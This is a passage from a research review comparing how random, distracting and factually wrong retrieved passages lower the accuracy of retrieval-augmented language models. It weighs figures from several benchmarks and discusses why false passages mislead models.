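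Leto and colleagues noticed this problem and ran a narrower version of the experiment with near neighbours. Mistral's accuracy was 49.9% with passages ranked about fifth to tenth and 49.2% with those ranked about 95th to 100th. Llama 2's accuracy fell further, from 47.4% to 43.1% and 41.8% respectively. For both models, the closer passages did no more harm than the distant ones, and for Mistral both sets did much less harm than the passages from the bins.

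This result doesn't necessarily contradict the results for distracting passages, because the noise here was anything outside the five golden passages. A passage ranked sixth for an ambiguous question may well contain one of its answers, and then it helps. Cuconasu and colleagues used only passages without the answer. The near-neighbour test therefore measures the net effect of a mix of helpful and harmful passages, so a small loss is compatible with serious harm from the passages that lack an answer.

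### Measuring how distracting a passage is

The division into random and distracting passages puts a passage that barely touches the topic in the same class as one that nearly answers the question. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced it with a score. They show a reader one irrelevant passage *p* with the question *q*, and tell it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain an answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the reader answers anyway:

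$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

A score of 0 means that the reader always abstains, and 1 means that it never does. Computing the score requires no golden passage, second model or generated text, because the probability of abstention can be read directly from the model. However, a reader may ignore the instruction and answer from parametric knowledge, which would raise the score of a harmless passage. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this affects all passages for a question alike, so their ranking does not change.

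They collected candidates in several ways and discarded any that contained the answer string or, according to an entailment model, supported the answer:

- **Ordinary search.** They took the highest-ranked passage that didn't answer the question, with or without a reranker, a second model that reorders the first results.
- **Answer-skewed search.** They subtracted the vector of the correct answer *a* from the vector of the question, *E*(*q*) − λ*E*(*a*), so that the search favours passages near the question and away from the answer. The weight λ sets how strongly.
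- **Related topic.** A language model wrote a passage on a neighbouring subject, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son for a question about Lincoln's own.
- **Hypothetical.** The passage describes a setting in which the answer would differ, such as what ancient Roman couples did on a fifth wedding anniversary.
- **Negation.** The passage mentions a wrong answer and denies it.
- **Modal statement.** The passage offers a wrong answer as a possibility, with words such as "may have been".

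The last two come close to erroneous passages, since they name a wrong answer to the question asked, though they don't assert it.

Search with a reranker supplied the most distracting passage more often than any other method, but for about 48% of questions another method supplied a more distracting one. Among the kinds of generated passage, modal statements distracted most and related-topic passages least. This fits the copying that Yoran and colleagues found, because a related-topic passage contains no candidate answer to copy.

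Amiraz and colleagues tested whether a passage's score predicts how much it lowers accuracy. They gave seven models questions from Natural Questions, each with the golden passage and one other passage. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, and averaged accuracy over both passage orders. A weak distracting passage (a score below 0.2) lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model, and a hard one (above 0.8) lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. With hard passages, Llama 3.3 70B lost the least, falling from 81.1% to 75.2%, and Qwen2.5 3B lost the most, falling from 80.9% to 69.4%.

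These losses are smaller than the 13.7 points by which one distracting passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy, even though the passages were chosen to be hard. The reader models are newer and the prompts differ, so this comparison can't isolate why the losses are smaller. Still, distracting passages, unlike random ones, continue to lower accuracy substantially outside the 2024 settings.

A single distracting passage can be enough to cause a wrong answer. Falcon3 3B was asked which film has the song "On the Road Again" and given a golden passage naming *Honeysuckle Rose* and a second passage that described *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. It answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The second passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 for Falcon3 3B but only 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B.

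Such differences matter for the claim that distraction is a property of the passage itself. *Beyond Relevance*, a shorter account of the same work by Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, reports rank correlations between models of 0.47 to 0.76. Models tend to be distracted by the same passages, but at the lower end of that range a passage that is hard for one model may be easy for another. The fixed cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 also compare scores across questions, so defending the measure as a ranking within each question doesn't justify them. Some passages may count as "hard" only because they belong to questions on which the model tends not to abstain.

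### Distraction or just a longer prompt?

Every added passage also makes the prompt longer, so Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) held the length fixed in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* to see what effect remained. Each prompt contained 20 excerpts of 50 words from SQuAD passages, one of them golden. In one condition, the other 19 were BM25's top results, excluding any that contained the answer. In the other, 15 of the 19 came from far down the ranking.

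Phi-2 scored 52.5% exact match with the golden excerpt alone, 24.5% with 19 distracting excerpts added, and 30.5% after all but four of those were exchanged for less similar ones. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 51.5%, 22.0% and 26.5%, though its final gain was within the range of chance. At equal length, less similar passages do less harm. Most of the loss remained, however, and the experiment can't show why, because the four remaining distracting excerpts may have caused most of it. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) found in *The First Drop of Ink* that in prompts of 128,000 tokens, a small share of distracting passages accounts for much of the total loss.

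In the Repantis experiment, Phi-2 scored 24.5% by exact match and 70.0% by containment with 19 distracting excerpts, so many answers that failed exact match contained the reference answer along with other words. Noise can lower exact match by changing how a reader phrases an answer as well as by changing the answer.

The length of the excerpts mattered even more. With 80 words each, Qwen2.5 scored 31.0% with the golden excerpt alone and 29.5% when 19 distracting ones were added, and replacing 15 of those recovered no accuracy. Lengthening the excerpts from 50 to 80 words thus shrank the measured loss from 29.5 points to 1.5. Repantis and colleagues attribute the higher golden-only score at 50 words to the way they cut the golden excerpt, which centred it on the answer and removed the surrounding text. Their models are very small, so the absolute figures shouldn't be applied to larger ones.

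### Position of the golden passage

In the Llama 2 table, the position of the golden passage affects accuracy as much as the kind of noise does. With 18 distracting passages, accuracy is 37.9% when the golden passage is next to the question, 23.6% when it comes first, and 18.0% when it is in the middle. Researchers call the lower accuracy for middle positions "lost in the middle".

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, tested whether distracting passages, like relevant ones, have more effect in some positions than in others. They gave Qwen2.5 7B five passages and had another language model judge the answers. With one golden and four weakly distracting passages, accuracy ranged from 79.0% when the golden passage was second to 82.7% when it was last, next to the question. The distracting effect of a hard distracting passage was also U-shaped,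 at 36–44% at the ends of the list and 28–34% in the middle. Replacing one weak passage with a hard one lowered accuracy by about 6 points when the hard passage was in the middle and about 7 when it was last.

Reordering passages barely helps when they come from a search, because the top results contain both golden passages and hard distracting ones, and an order that moves the golden passages into good positions moves the distracting ones there too. With the top five results of a strong retriever and a reranker, Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5% under five orderings, one of them random. None of the other four differed significantly from the random one, for this model or for three smaller ones.

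### Better retrievers, more distracting passages

Both experiments on the distracting effect also found that better search brings more distracting passages. In *The Distracting Effect*, irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking had higher distraction scores than those further down, and a reranker raised the average score in the top five. Amiraz and colleagues argue that a passage that misleads the retriever is also likely to mislead the model answering the question. In the 2025 position experiments, the retrieval systems that found more golden passages also returned the most distracting irrelevant ones. The dense retrievers returned at least one hard distracting passage in their top ten results for over 60% of questions.

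The paper concludes that retrieved passages degrade accuracy in more than 60% of questions, but its measurement doesn't show that. Accuracy fell by 6 to 11 points, so a hard passage in the list often leaves the answer unchanged.

These findings are not a reason to use a weaker retriever. With the top five results in rank order, Qwen2.5 7B answered 68.0% of questions correctly using the dense retriever BGE and 51.2% using BM25. BGE's extra golden passages raised accuracy far more than its extra distraction lowered it.

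## How much more do factually wrong passages lower accuracy?

Erroneous passages lower accuracy the most in nearly every comparison, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the design of the experiment. Adding a passage made erroneous by swapping a name to a golden passage lowers exact match by about 4 to 13 points, while adding a distracting passage lowers it by 2 to 12. In a test where a language model wrote the false passages and the reader chose from a list of answers that included false ones, accuracy fell by over 40 points, and readers did worse than with no passages.

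### Three tests that use the same questions for both kinds

Tang and colleagues tested random passages on four ordinary question sets and factually wrong passages on ConFiQA, so we can't tell from their figures which kind lowers accuracy more. RAG-Bench, ACoRN and NoiserBench allow that comparison.

On RAG-Bench, Fang and colleagues gave the reader one golden passage and one noise passage per question. Kim and colleagues gave their reader, Llama 3.1 8B, only a summary of the passages, written by a smaller model, T5-large. Their figures below are for the version of T5-large trained on data without added noise. Both groups scored free-form answers by exact match. Wu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and their averages cover seven question sets, one of which, RGB, has 300 questions about recent news.

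The last three columns give the points lost from the golden-only baseline. A minus sign marks a gain.

| Test | Reader | Golden-only accuracy (%) | Random | Distracting | Erroneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Bench | Llama 2 7B | 51.8 | 8.9 | 12.1 | 13.4 |
| RAG-Bench | Llama 2 13B | 55.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| RAG-Bench | Llama 2 70B | 56.6 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| RAG-Bench | Qwen 7B | 47.1 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 10.2 |
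| RAG-Bench | Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 0.2 | 5.3 | 10.1 |
| RAG-Bench | ChatGPT-3.5 | 60.5 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| ACoRN, Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | – | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| ACoRN, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9 | – | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| ACoRN, PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4 | – | 5.8 | 10.7 |
| NoiserBench, seven sets | Llama 3 8B | 86.6 | −2.2 | 1.2 | 41.0 |
| NoiserBench, seven sets | Qwen2 7B | 86.5 | −0.1 | 2.8 | 52.5 |
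| NoiserBench, RGB only | Average of eight models | 72.2 | 9.9 | 6.0 | 46.8 |

The NoiserBench losses given here are calculated from the accuracies in the paper, because some of the differences that Wu and colleagues print beside them don't match. For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, random passages raised accuracy from 93.06% to 96.53%, a gain of 3.47 points, but the paper gives the gain as 0.47. The averages over the seven datasets match the accuracies only if Natural Questions contributes 807 questions, not the 500 that the paper lists.

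### Swapped names

The RAG-Bench readers date from 2023 and are several generations old, so the comparison between kinds of noise is more useful than the absolute sizes of their losses. All six models lost least to random passages and most to erroneous ones. On average they lost 2.9 points to a random passage, 6.6 to a distracting one and 9.3 to an erroneous one. The loss from a distracting passage, which lacked the answer, was about 70% of the loss from an erroneous passage, which gave a wrong answer.

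The remaining 2.7 points are only a rough estimate of how much the false statement itself lowers accuracy, because the erroneous passage, unlike the distracting one, began as a golden passage.

Llama 2 13B lost almost as much accuracy to a distracting passage as to an erroneous one. The difference was 0.8 points, or 24 of 3,000 questions, and by token F1 the losses were 7.0 and 7.2 points. Qwen 14B lost nearly twice as much to an erroneous passage as to a distracting one. Erroneous passages lowered accuracy more for all six models, but the extra loss ranged from under one point to almost five.

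Fang and colleagues call the influence of random passages "marginal". That fits ChatGPT-3.5 and Qwen 14B, which each lost 0.2 points, but not Llama 2 7B, which lost 8.9 points to random passages, two-thirds of the 13.4 it lost to erroneous ones. The largest Llama 2 model lost 1.4 points to random passages and 8.3 to erroneous ones. In this test, it was much better than the smallest at ignoring unrelated text but only somewhat better at resisting false statements.

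In the ACoRN results, erroneous passages lowered accuracy about twice as much as distracting ones on all three question sets. On PopQA, Llama 3.1 answered 24 fewer of the 413 questions correctly with a distracting passage and 44 fewer with an erroneous one. On Natural Questions, it answered 26 and 56 fewer out of 1,417. Kim and colleagues say distracting passages have a minor effect on capable summarisers. That is reasonable for Natural Questions but less so for PopQA, where many subjects are obscure and distracting passages lowered accuracy by 5.8 points.

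The reader saw only a summary written by T5-large, so these losses depend on both models. T5-large may have left out the false statement, so the reader never saw it. It may also have left out the true one, leaving the reader with only its own knowledge to counter the error. Exact match alone can't show which happened more often.

The paper's first experiment used a different summariser, Flan-T5-large, without further training. Adding noise lowered its exact match by between 5.68% and 15.92%. Neither the paper nor Kim's thesis, which repeats the sentence, specifies whether these are percentage points or percentages of the golden-only score. The wording closely resembles a sentence in the RAG-Bench paper, where the percentages are points. The sizes, however, look more like relative losses, since the ACoRN losses in the table are 1.8 to 10.7 points, or 3.6% to 16.6% of the golden-only scores.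 The figures could still be points, as the summariser may have lost more without further training. The losses in the table are safer to quote because the evidence doesn't settle which reading is right.

### Written falsehoods and a list of answers

On NoiserBench, adding erroneous passages to those with the right answer lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 86.6% to 45.6% and Qwen2 7B's from 86.5% to 34.0%. Both models did better with no passages, scoring 51.6% and 43.0%. The table shows Llama 3's accuracy, in per cent, on each question set.

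| Question set | No retrieval | Golden only | Golden and distracting | Golden and erroneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 61.3 | 93.1 | 90.6 | 58.9 |
| RGB | 47.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 36.3 |
| HotpotQA | 53.8 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 44.2 |
| 2WikiMQA | 34.4 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| Bamboogle | 32.0 | 87.2 | 93.6 | 61.6 |
| StrategyQA | 58.8 | 73.4 | 69.4 | 43.2 |
| TempQA | 50.5 | 91.9 | 93.0 | 67.7 |

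The loss from factually wrong passages ranged from 24 points on TempQA, whose questions concern dates and periods, to 59 points on 2WikiMQA, whose questions need several facts. Llama 3's accuracy fell below its no-retrieval baseline on five of the seven sets, all except Bamboogle and TempQA, and the same was true of Qwen2. On Bamboogle, Llama 3 scored almost twice as high with the golden passage and false ones as it did without retrieval.

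Wu and colleagues also ran eight models on RGB, and all eight did worse with a golden passage and false ones than with no passages. Adding false passages to the golden one lowered accuracy least for Llama 2 13B, by 15 points, but that model answered only 29.3% of the questions correctly with the golden passage alone. The largest drop was 63 points, for Baichuan2 13B. Llama 3 70B fell from 76.0% to 42.3%, and it scored 60.0% with no passages.

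Distracting passages did very little harm overall on NoiserBench, partly because gains on some datasets offset losses on others. For example, Llama 3 gained 6.4 points from them on Bamboogle and lost 4.0 on StrategyQA.

Whether random or distracting passages lower accuracy more also varies more than RAG-Bench suggests. On RGB, random passages lowered the accuracy of four of the eight models (Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 13B and Baichuan2 13B) by 11 to 28 points, more than distracting passages did. The other four models lost nothing or gained slightly from random passages. Erroneous passages lowered accuracy the most for all eight models.

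### Noise among search results

Park and Lee (2024) make another comparison in *Toward Robust RALMs*, but they measure the loss differently. They gave each model the top five passages from a search and kept only the questions it answered correctly under answer containment. They then added one more passage and measured the share of those answers that stayed correct.

Park and Lee added a random, distracting or erroneous passage. A language model wrote the distracting passages about subjects similar to the question's. For a question about the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, it wrote about Jesse Douglas and the Fields Medal. For the erroneous passages, they replaced the right answer with a similar name, and a model wrote a passage supporting the resulting false sentence.

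On Natural Questions, the seven models with figures for all three kinds of passage lost 3–9% of their correct answers to a random passage, 9–21% to a distracting one and 17–42% to an erroneous one. GPT-4o mini, for example, lost 2.7%, 9.1% and 25.2%. The comparison isn't exact because only the prompts for random and distracting passages let the model reply that the question was unanswerable. Park and Lee give figures for Gemma 7B under a single prompt, and the gap is still large. The model lost 16.2% of its correct answers to a distracting passage and 42.1% to an erroneous one.

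These percentages are shares of the answers a model originally got right, so a model that answers 60% of questions correctly and loses a quarter of those answers drops 15 percentage points. The measure ignores answers that the extra passage corrects, so it overstates the net loss. Adding any text to the prompt changes some answers, and the loss from random passages gives an idea of how many. With factually wrong passages, however, most of the changed answers came from the false text. GPT-4o mini switched to the passage's false answer in 16.1% of cases and to something else in 9.0%.

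Tu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RbFT*, also began with the top five search results, but they replaced passages instead of adding them. They took random passages from the whole corpus and distracting ones from below rank 50. To make the erroneous passages, they had Llama 3.2 3B generate a wrong answer and rewrite the original passages to fit it. They tested two small models on 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and scored them by exact match. The baseline here is ordinary search, which finds no golden passage for some questions. The last three columns again give points lost.

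| Reader | Accuracy with unaltered search results (%) | Chance of replacing each passage | Random | Distracting | Erroneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.8 | 40% | 5.5 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.8 | 40% | 5.4 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.8 | 100% | 36.7 | 26.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.8 | 100% | 29.4 | 25.9 | 32.9 |

When passages had a 40% chance of being replaced, erroneous replacements lowered accuracy twice as much as the other kinds. Much of the loss from random passages probably comes from missing evidence, since a replacement can remove a golden passage. The extra 5 or 6 points lost with erroneous passages are then a fair estimate of the harm from the false answers. Distracting passages lowered accuracy no more than random ones, perhaps because passages from below rank 50 are often only loosely related to the question. Even with erroneous passages, both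 models stayed above their no-retrieval baselines of 26.5% and 20.8%.

When Tu and colleagues replaced every passage, Llama's accuracy fell more with random passages than with factually wrong ones. This is the one clear exception to the usual pattern, in which factually wrong passages do more harm, and the prompt may explain it. Llama answered 26.5% of questions correctly with no passages but only 7.1% with five random ones. The prompt told it to answer from the documents and output nothing else, so it may often have reported that the documents held no answer. In one of the paper's examples, Llama received passages about a baseball player and farming in Paraguay, and it answered "Neither" when asked which of two airports was closer to its city's business district.

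### Why the losses range from 4 points to more than 50

The tests differ most clearly on Natural Questions. Erroneous passages lowered accuracy by 4.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B in the ACoRN test and by 34.2 points for the closely related Llama 3 8B on NoiserBench.

Part of the gap comes from different baselines. With golden passages, readers got 87% right on NoiserBench and 47–61% on RAG-Bench, so the NoiserBench readers had more correct answers to lose. Dividing each loss by the golden-only score adjusts for this, but a large gap remains. The range for Park and Lee covers all eight of their models on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

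| Test | How the false passage was made | False passages per prompt | Form of answer | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Bench | Name swapped | One | Free | 10–26% |
| ACoRN | Name swapped | One, summarised with the golden passage | Free | 8–17% |
| Park and Lee | Written by a model | One, added to five search results | Free | 10–42% |
| NoiserBench, seven sets | Written by a model | Probably two | Multiple choice | 47–61% |

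The false passages clearly differ, since a swapped name can leave clues to the right answer, whereas each NoiserBench passage argued directly for a falsehood. ChatGPT also wrote evidence for right answers from a matching prompt with the same 50-word limit, so style and length would have given the reader little help in telling true from false.

Wu and colleagues probably also used more false passages than RAG-Bench and ACoRN, which pair the golden passage with a single erroneous one. They placed the golden passage in the middle of the list, which requires at least two others, and each question has two false options. If each option had its own passage, the false passages outnumbered the golden one.

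The multiple-choice format probably widens the gap between erroneous and distracting passages by increasing the harm from the first and reducing the harm from the second. With erroneous passages, the reader sees the false answers twice, once in the passages and once among the options. It can also choose "Uncertain", which is a sensible response to contradictory passages but counts as an error. A distracting passage may contain a name that a reader would copy in a free answer, but that name is unlikely to be among the options. The reader is therefore less likely to make this mistake, which lowers accuracy by several points on RAG-Bench.

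However, the loss can apparently be large even when the model isn't given a list of options. Liu and colleagues gave models a golden passage and two noise passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for a free-form answer and a confidence level. They report calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, this error was 0.14 with the golden passage alone, about 0.19 with two random or two distracting passages added, and 0.47 to 0.49 with two erroneous ones. The model's confidence hardly changed with the erroneous passages, so most of the increase in error must reflect lower accuracy. That suggests accuracy fell by roughly 30 points, much closer to the loss on NoiserBench than on RAG-Bench.

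None of these studies varied the answer format while keeping the passages the same, so we don't know how much each cause contributes. Park and Lee's design is probably the closest match for a system whose users ask open questions, because those users don't supply a list of options, and a false web page is more likely to contain arguments for its claim than a single swapped name. Their results suggest that one such page among the search results can make a model wrongly answer between a tenth and two-fifths of the questions it would otherwise get right.

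## Why do wrong passages do more damage than irrelevant ones?

Wrong passages probably do more damage than irrelevant ones mostly because they give a specific wrong answer to the question and their topic doesn't reveal the error. Models also tend to accept what a passage says even when they would answer correctly without it. Studies of models' internal workings fit this explanation but don't yet prove it. Some experiments exaggerate the damage because they create the wrong passage by altering one that supported the correct answer, which removes that support. Wrong passages still do more harm in experiments that avoid this.

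### A ready-made wrong answer

Longpre and colleagues illustrate entity substitution with the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?" The table shows their golden and erroneous passages, slightly shortened, next to two irrelevant passages written for comparison.

| Kind | Passage | Other countries named | Named as the enemy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. | Germany | Yes |
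| Random | Atlantic puffins lay a single egg each year. | None | – |
| Distracting | The first American troops landed in France in June 1917. | France | No |
| Erroneous | The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. | Taiwan | Yes |

The random passage contains no wrong answer to copy. The distracting passage names a country, but a reader has to misread the sentence to conclude that America fought France. A reader that treats the erroneous passage as it should treat a golden one will answer "Taiwan". If the prompt contains both the golden and the erroneous passage, careful reading doesn't help the reader choose between them, because each answers the question.

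Models may choose "Taiwan" partly because the word appears in the context. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 XL and four Llama models a short context followed by a question about something else, such as which continent Greece is on. They recorded the logit (the raw score that a model converts into a probability) of each possible next token. Any token that had appeared in the context scored higher, even a random word such as "Promotion", an effect they call contextual entrainment. The token's probability, typically between 0.001% and 0.1% without the context, could rise by a factor of 10 to 100.

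If entrainment makes a word 100 times more probable, a word that started at 0.001% reaches only 0.1%, but one that started at 0.1% reaches 10%. Entrainment should therefore matter most for words that were already conceivable answers, such as a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one, and less for an unrelated word like "puffins."

Niu and colleagues also found that false contexts had a stronger effect than true ones. "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia". This is limited evidence about wrong passages, because the question was about Greece and the false statement didn't answer it. Entrainment makes a wrong answer more likely, but in their test on capital cities, the correct answer remained the top-ranked token on average.

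There is more direct evidence that a wrong answer has to be of the right type to mislead a model. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with a name, their model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. It gave the substitute answer much more often when the original was a person, place or organisation.

Copying doesn't account for all the errors, however. A false statement can apparently also lead a model to give a different wrong answer. Longpre and colleagues' model often gave neither the original answer nor the substitute. They read 40 such answers from the experiment with same-type substitutes, and nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. Given a passage in which the restaurant name "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile", the model translated it as "the oiled bird".

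### Relevance does not separate true from false

Language models are fairly good at noticing that a passage is about the wrong subject. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, gave three models relevant, distracting and random passages. They recorded each model's hidden state (the list of numbers it computes at each layer) at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 4 Scout, prompts with random passages formed a separate group by layer 23. Prompts with relevant and distracting passages were still mixed together at layer 35 and had only partly separated by the final layer. The model seems to detect early that a passage is off topic, but only late and unreliably that an on-topic passage lacks the answer.

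The answers show the same difference. The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA questions that it could answer correctly without any passage. Each prompt contained one passage.

| Passage | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Declined to answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Distracting | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 |
| Random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 |

With a random passage, Gemma almost always declined to answer, but with a distracting one it gave a wrong answer 30% of the time. Exact match counts both refusals and wrong answers as failures. Gemma's refusals support the earlier suspicion that Tu and colleagues' model did so badly with five random passages because it was declining to answer. Without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, Gemma rarely declined and got 89.4% of the same questions right with a random passage.

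Yeh and Li didn't test erroneous passages, but these should be at least as hard to filter out as distracting ones. An entity-substituted passage matches the question as well as the golden passage it came from, so a reader model that filters passages by topic has no basis for rejecting it.

In the ACoRN tests, erroneous passages did about twice as much damage as distracting ones, even though both look relevant. Relevance can explain why random passages usually do the least damage, but not why erroneous passages do more than distracting ones. The most obvious possible cause of that difference is the rival answer in the erroneous passages.

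### When readers believe the passage over what they know

A reader model that can answer a question correctly without retrieval could reject a false answer in a retrieved passage. Since 2021, researchers have studied how often this happens, and their early results conflicted.

Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, to answer questions from one passage, then replaced the answer in that passage. They kept only questions that T5 had answered correctly with the original passage. They measured reliance on training with the memorisation ratio:

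$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of questions on which the model still gives the original answer, and *p_s* is the share on which it gives the substitute. The version trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time and kept the original up to 20% of the time. A version trained on news questions kept the original up to 75% of the time. On questions close to the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

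Much of this was memory of T5's question-answering training data. In one comparison, the ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers also appeared in that data and 1.5% on the others. T5 therefore had little protection against a false passage when the answer was not in that data.

Longpre and colleagues considered a high ratio a fault because a model that ignores its passage can't take in new facts, but it is a strength for someone worried about wrong passages.

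Xie and colleagues gave eight larger models the same choice in a multiple-choice test. With passages made by entity substitution, the models mostly kept their own answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. When the only evidence was a coherent false passage written by ChatGPT, they readily accepted it. Because the same models were tested on both kinds of passage, this is good evidence that clumsy substitutions caused some of the earlier resistance to false passages.

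They also gave models passages for both answers, which is closer to what happens when a search returns both a golden and an erroneous passage. The models showed a confirmation bias: they tended to choose the answer they would have given without any passages. This bias helps when the model's own answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. On PopQA, ChatGPT was right without passages 44.6% of the time and wrong 44.4% of the time. A model that knows little about the subject could reject the golden passage for the same reason that a better-informed model rejects the erroneous one.

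Newer models still often follow false passages. *FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions that had been checked to make sure models could already answer them. With ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, the models gave the false answer from the altered passage 58–78% of the time. The prompt told them to use only the references provided, so some of these answers came from following that instruction.

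Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on harder material in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They took multiple-choice questions in psychology, economics and health, kept 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and had a language model write an article supporting the most plausible wrong option. They also used two existing sets of false passages. The models usually chose the answer the false passage supported on every set except FaithEval, whose claims are openly absurd. GPT and Claude kept their own answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the two open-weight models.

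Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the article conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer, but this correlation doesn't show that detecting the conflict was the cause. Gemini and the open-weight models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but not in the justification they gave the user. Psychology questions misled the models most and produced the fewest warnings, which suggests that plausible errors are harder to detect and resist. Luo and colleagues' prompts contained no golden passage and listed the false answer among the options, so these rates probably overstate how often a false page would mislead models when it appears among good search results.

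A model's trust in its passages can't by itself explain why wrong passages do more damage than irrelevant ones, because the same trust makes golden passages useful. Trust matters here because an erroneous passage contains a false answer that the model can adopt, while a distracting one often doesn't. Weak knowledge of the subject seems to make both kinds of passage more harmful. In the ACoRN tests, distracting and erroneous passages both lowered accuracy more on the obscure subjects of PopQA than on Natural Questions.

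### Conflict and irrelevance inside the model

If a model processed false and irrelevant passages differently, its internal states might show why one does more harm. Yu and colleagues make the strongest claim of this kind. FIDES is a method for making a model follow its passages more closely. It runs the model twice for each token it generates, once with the passage and once without, and combines the two sets of logits:

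$$z^{\text{final}} = (1+\alpha)\, z^{\text{with}} - \alpha\, z^{\text{without}}$$

A larger α pushes the answer further from what the model would have written unaided. Three signals set α for each token:

- **Opposition** measures how much the passage changes the predicted probabilities of the next token.
- **Shift** measures how much it changes the hidden states, averaged over all layers.
- **Noise** measures how much the model's prediction changes between its middle and last layers.

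The rule is

$$\alpha = \max\big(0.1,\; 1.5\,(0.5 \cdot \text{Opposition} + 0.3 \cdot \text{Shift} + 0.2 \cdot \text{Noise})\big).$$

On Natural Questions passages with swapped answers, Llama 3 8B had an average Opposition of 0.58 on the tokens that gave the answer and 0.02 on function words such as "the". The conflict is therefore concentrated in the few tokens where the passage disagrees with the model's knowledge, as we would expect if the rival answer causes the harm.

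The evidence about irrelevant text is less direct. Yu and colleagues mixed random passages into Llama 3 8B's search results for PopQA. At a noise share of 50%, accuracy fell by 12.8 points with ordinary generation, 14.1 with a fixed α, and 5.7 with FIDES. They explain that irrelevant text produces "far weaker" signals than a conflict, so α falls and the model relies more on its own knowledge. But they publish no signal values for irrelevant text, so the weaker signals are an inference from FIDES's smaller loss. The 12.8-point loss is also well above the 0 to 3 points lost with 14 random passages in the revised-prompt experiments. The random passages may have replaced useful ones, but Yu and colleagues don't make clear whether they added or substituted them.

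Their figures for conflicting text also have a problem. With the reported Opposition (0.58) and Shift (0.08) on answer tokens, the rule gives an average α of at most 0.77, even if Noise is at its maximum of 1, but they report 0.84. For the same model, they report an average α of 0.51 when the passage agrees with what the model learned in training, yet the average over all tokens in the conflict test works out lower, at about 0.34. The two averages may cover answers of different lengths, but they make it hard to treat α as a simple gauge of conflict.

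In Yeh and Li's experiments, a random passage on its own moved the final hidden state further from the no-passage state than a distracting or relevant one did, which seems to contradict the claim about weak signals. Most of that movement probably reflects the model preparing to decline to answer, because it largely disappeared in models without instruction tuning, which seldom declined. When Yeh and Li put one relevant passage among three random ones, the hidden state stayed close to its position with the relevant passage alone. Accuracy on the TriviaQA questions that Gemma already knew fell only from 90.4% to 87.7%, compared with 82.6% when the other three passages were distracting. Yu and colleagues also mixed random passages with search results, so both sets of findings could be right. Either way, a large change in the hidden state is not a reliable sign of a conflict or a wrong answer.

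Fang and colleagues compared all the kinds of passage in one analysis by plotting the last token's hidden state in two dimensions for three fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B. The states did not separate clearly by type of noise in the version trained only with golden passages or in the one trained with a mixture of search results and random passages. In the third version, which was also trained to classify the type of noise, prompts with erroneous passages formed a distant group, while the golden-only, random and distracting prompts stayed close together. The researchers take this as support for their training method. It doesn't show that ordinary models recognise false passages, since the separation appeared only after training that rewarded it. The plotting method, t-SNE, also distorts distances between groups, so the plot is not a reliable measure of how far apart they are.

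A model's confidence may also be a sign of conflict, but the results differ here too. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, T5 was more confident with the original passage than with the altered one in 64–74% of cases, depending on the question set. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, erroneous passages hardly changed the model's stated confidence.

Experiments that switch off parts of a model come closer to showing causes. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and Niu and colleagues searched for the ones that produce contextual entrainment. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 among Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads. With all heads on, the wrong answer from the context ranked about 38th on average among the possible next tokens. With those 36 off, it fell to about 1,290th, much closer to its rank of about 1,760th without any context. Accuracy on translation, spelling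 and arithmetic hardly changed.

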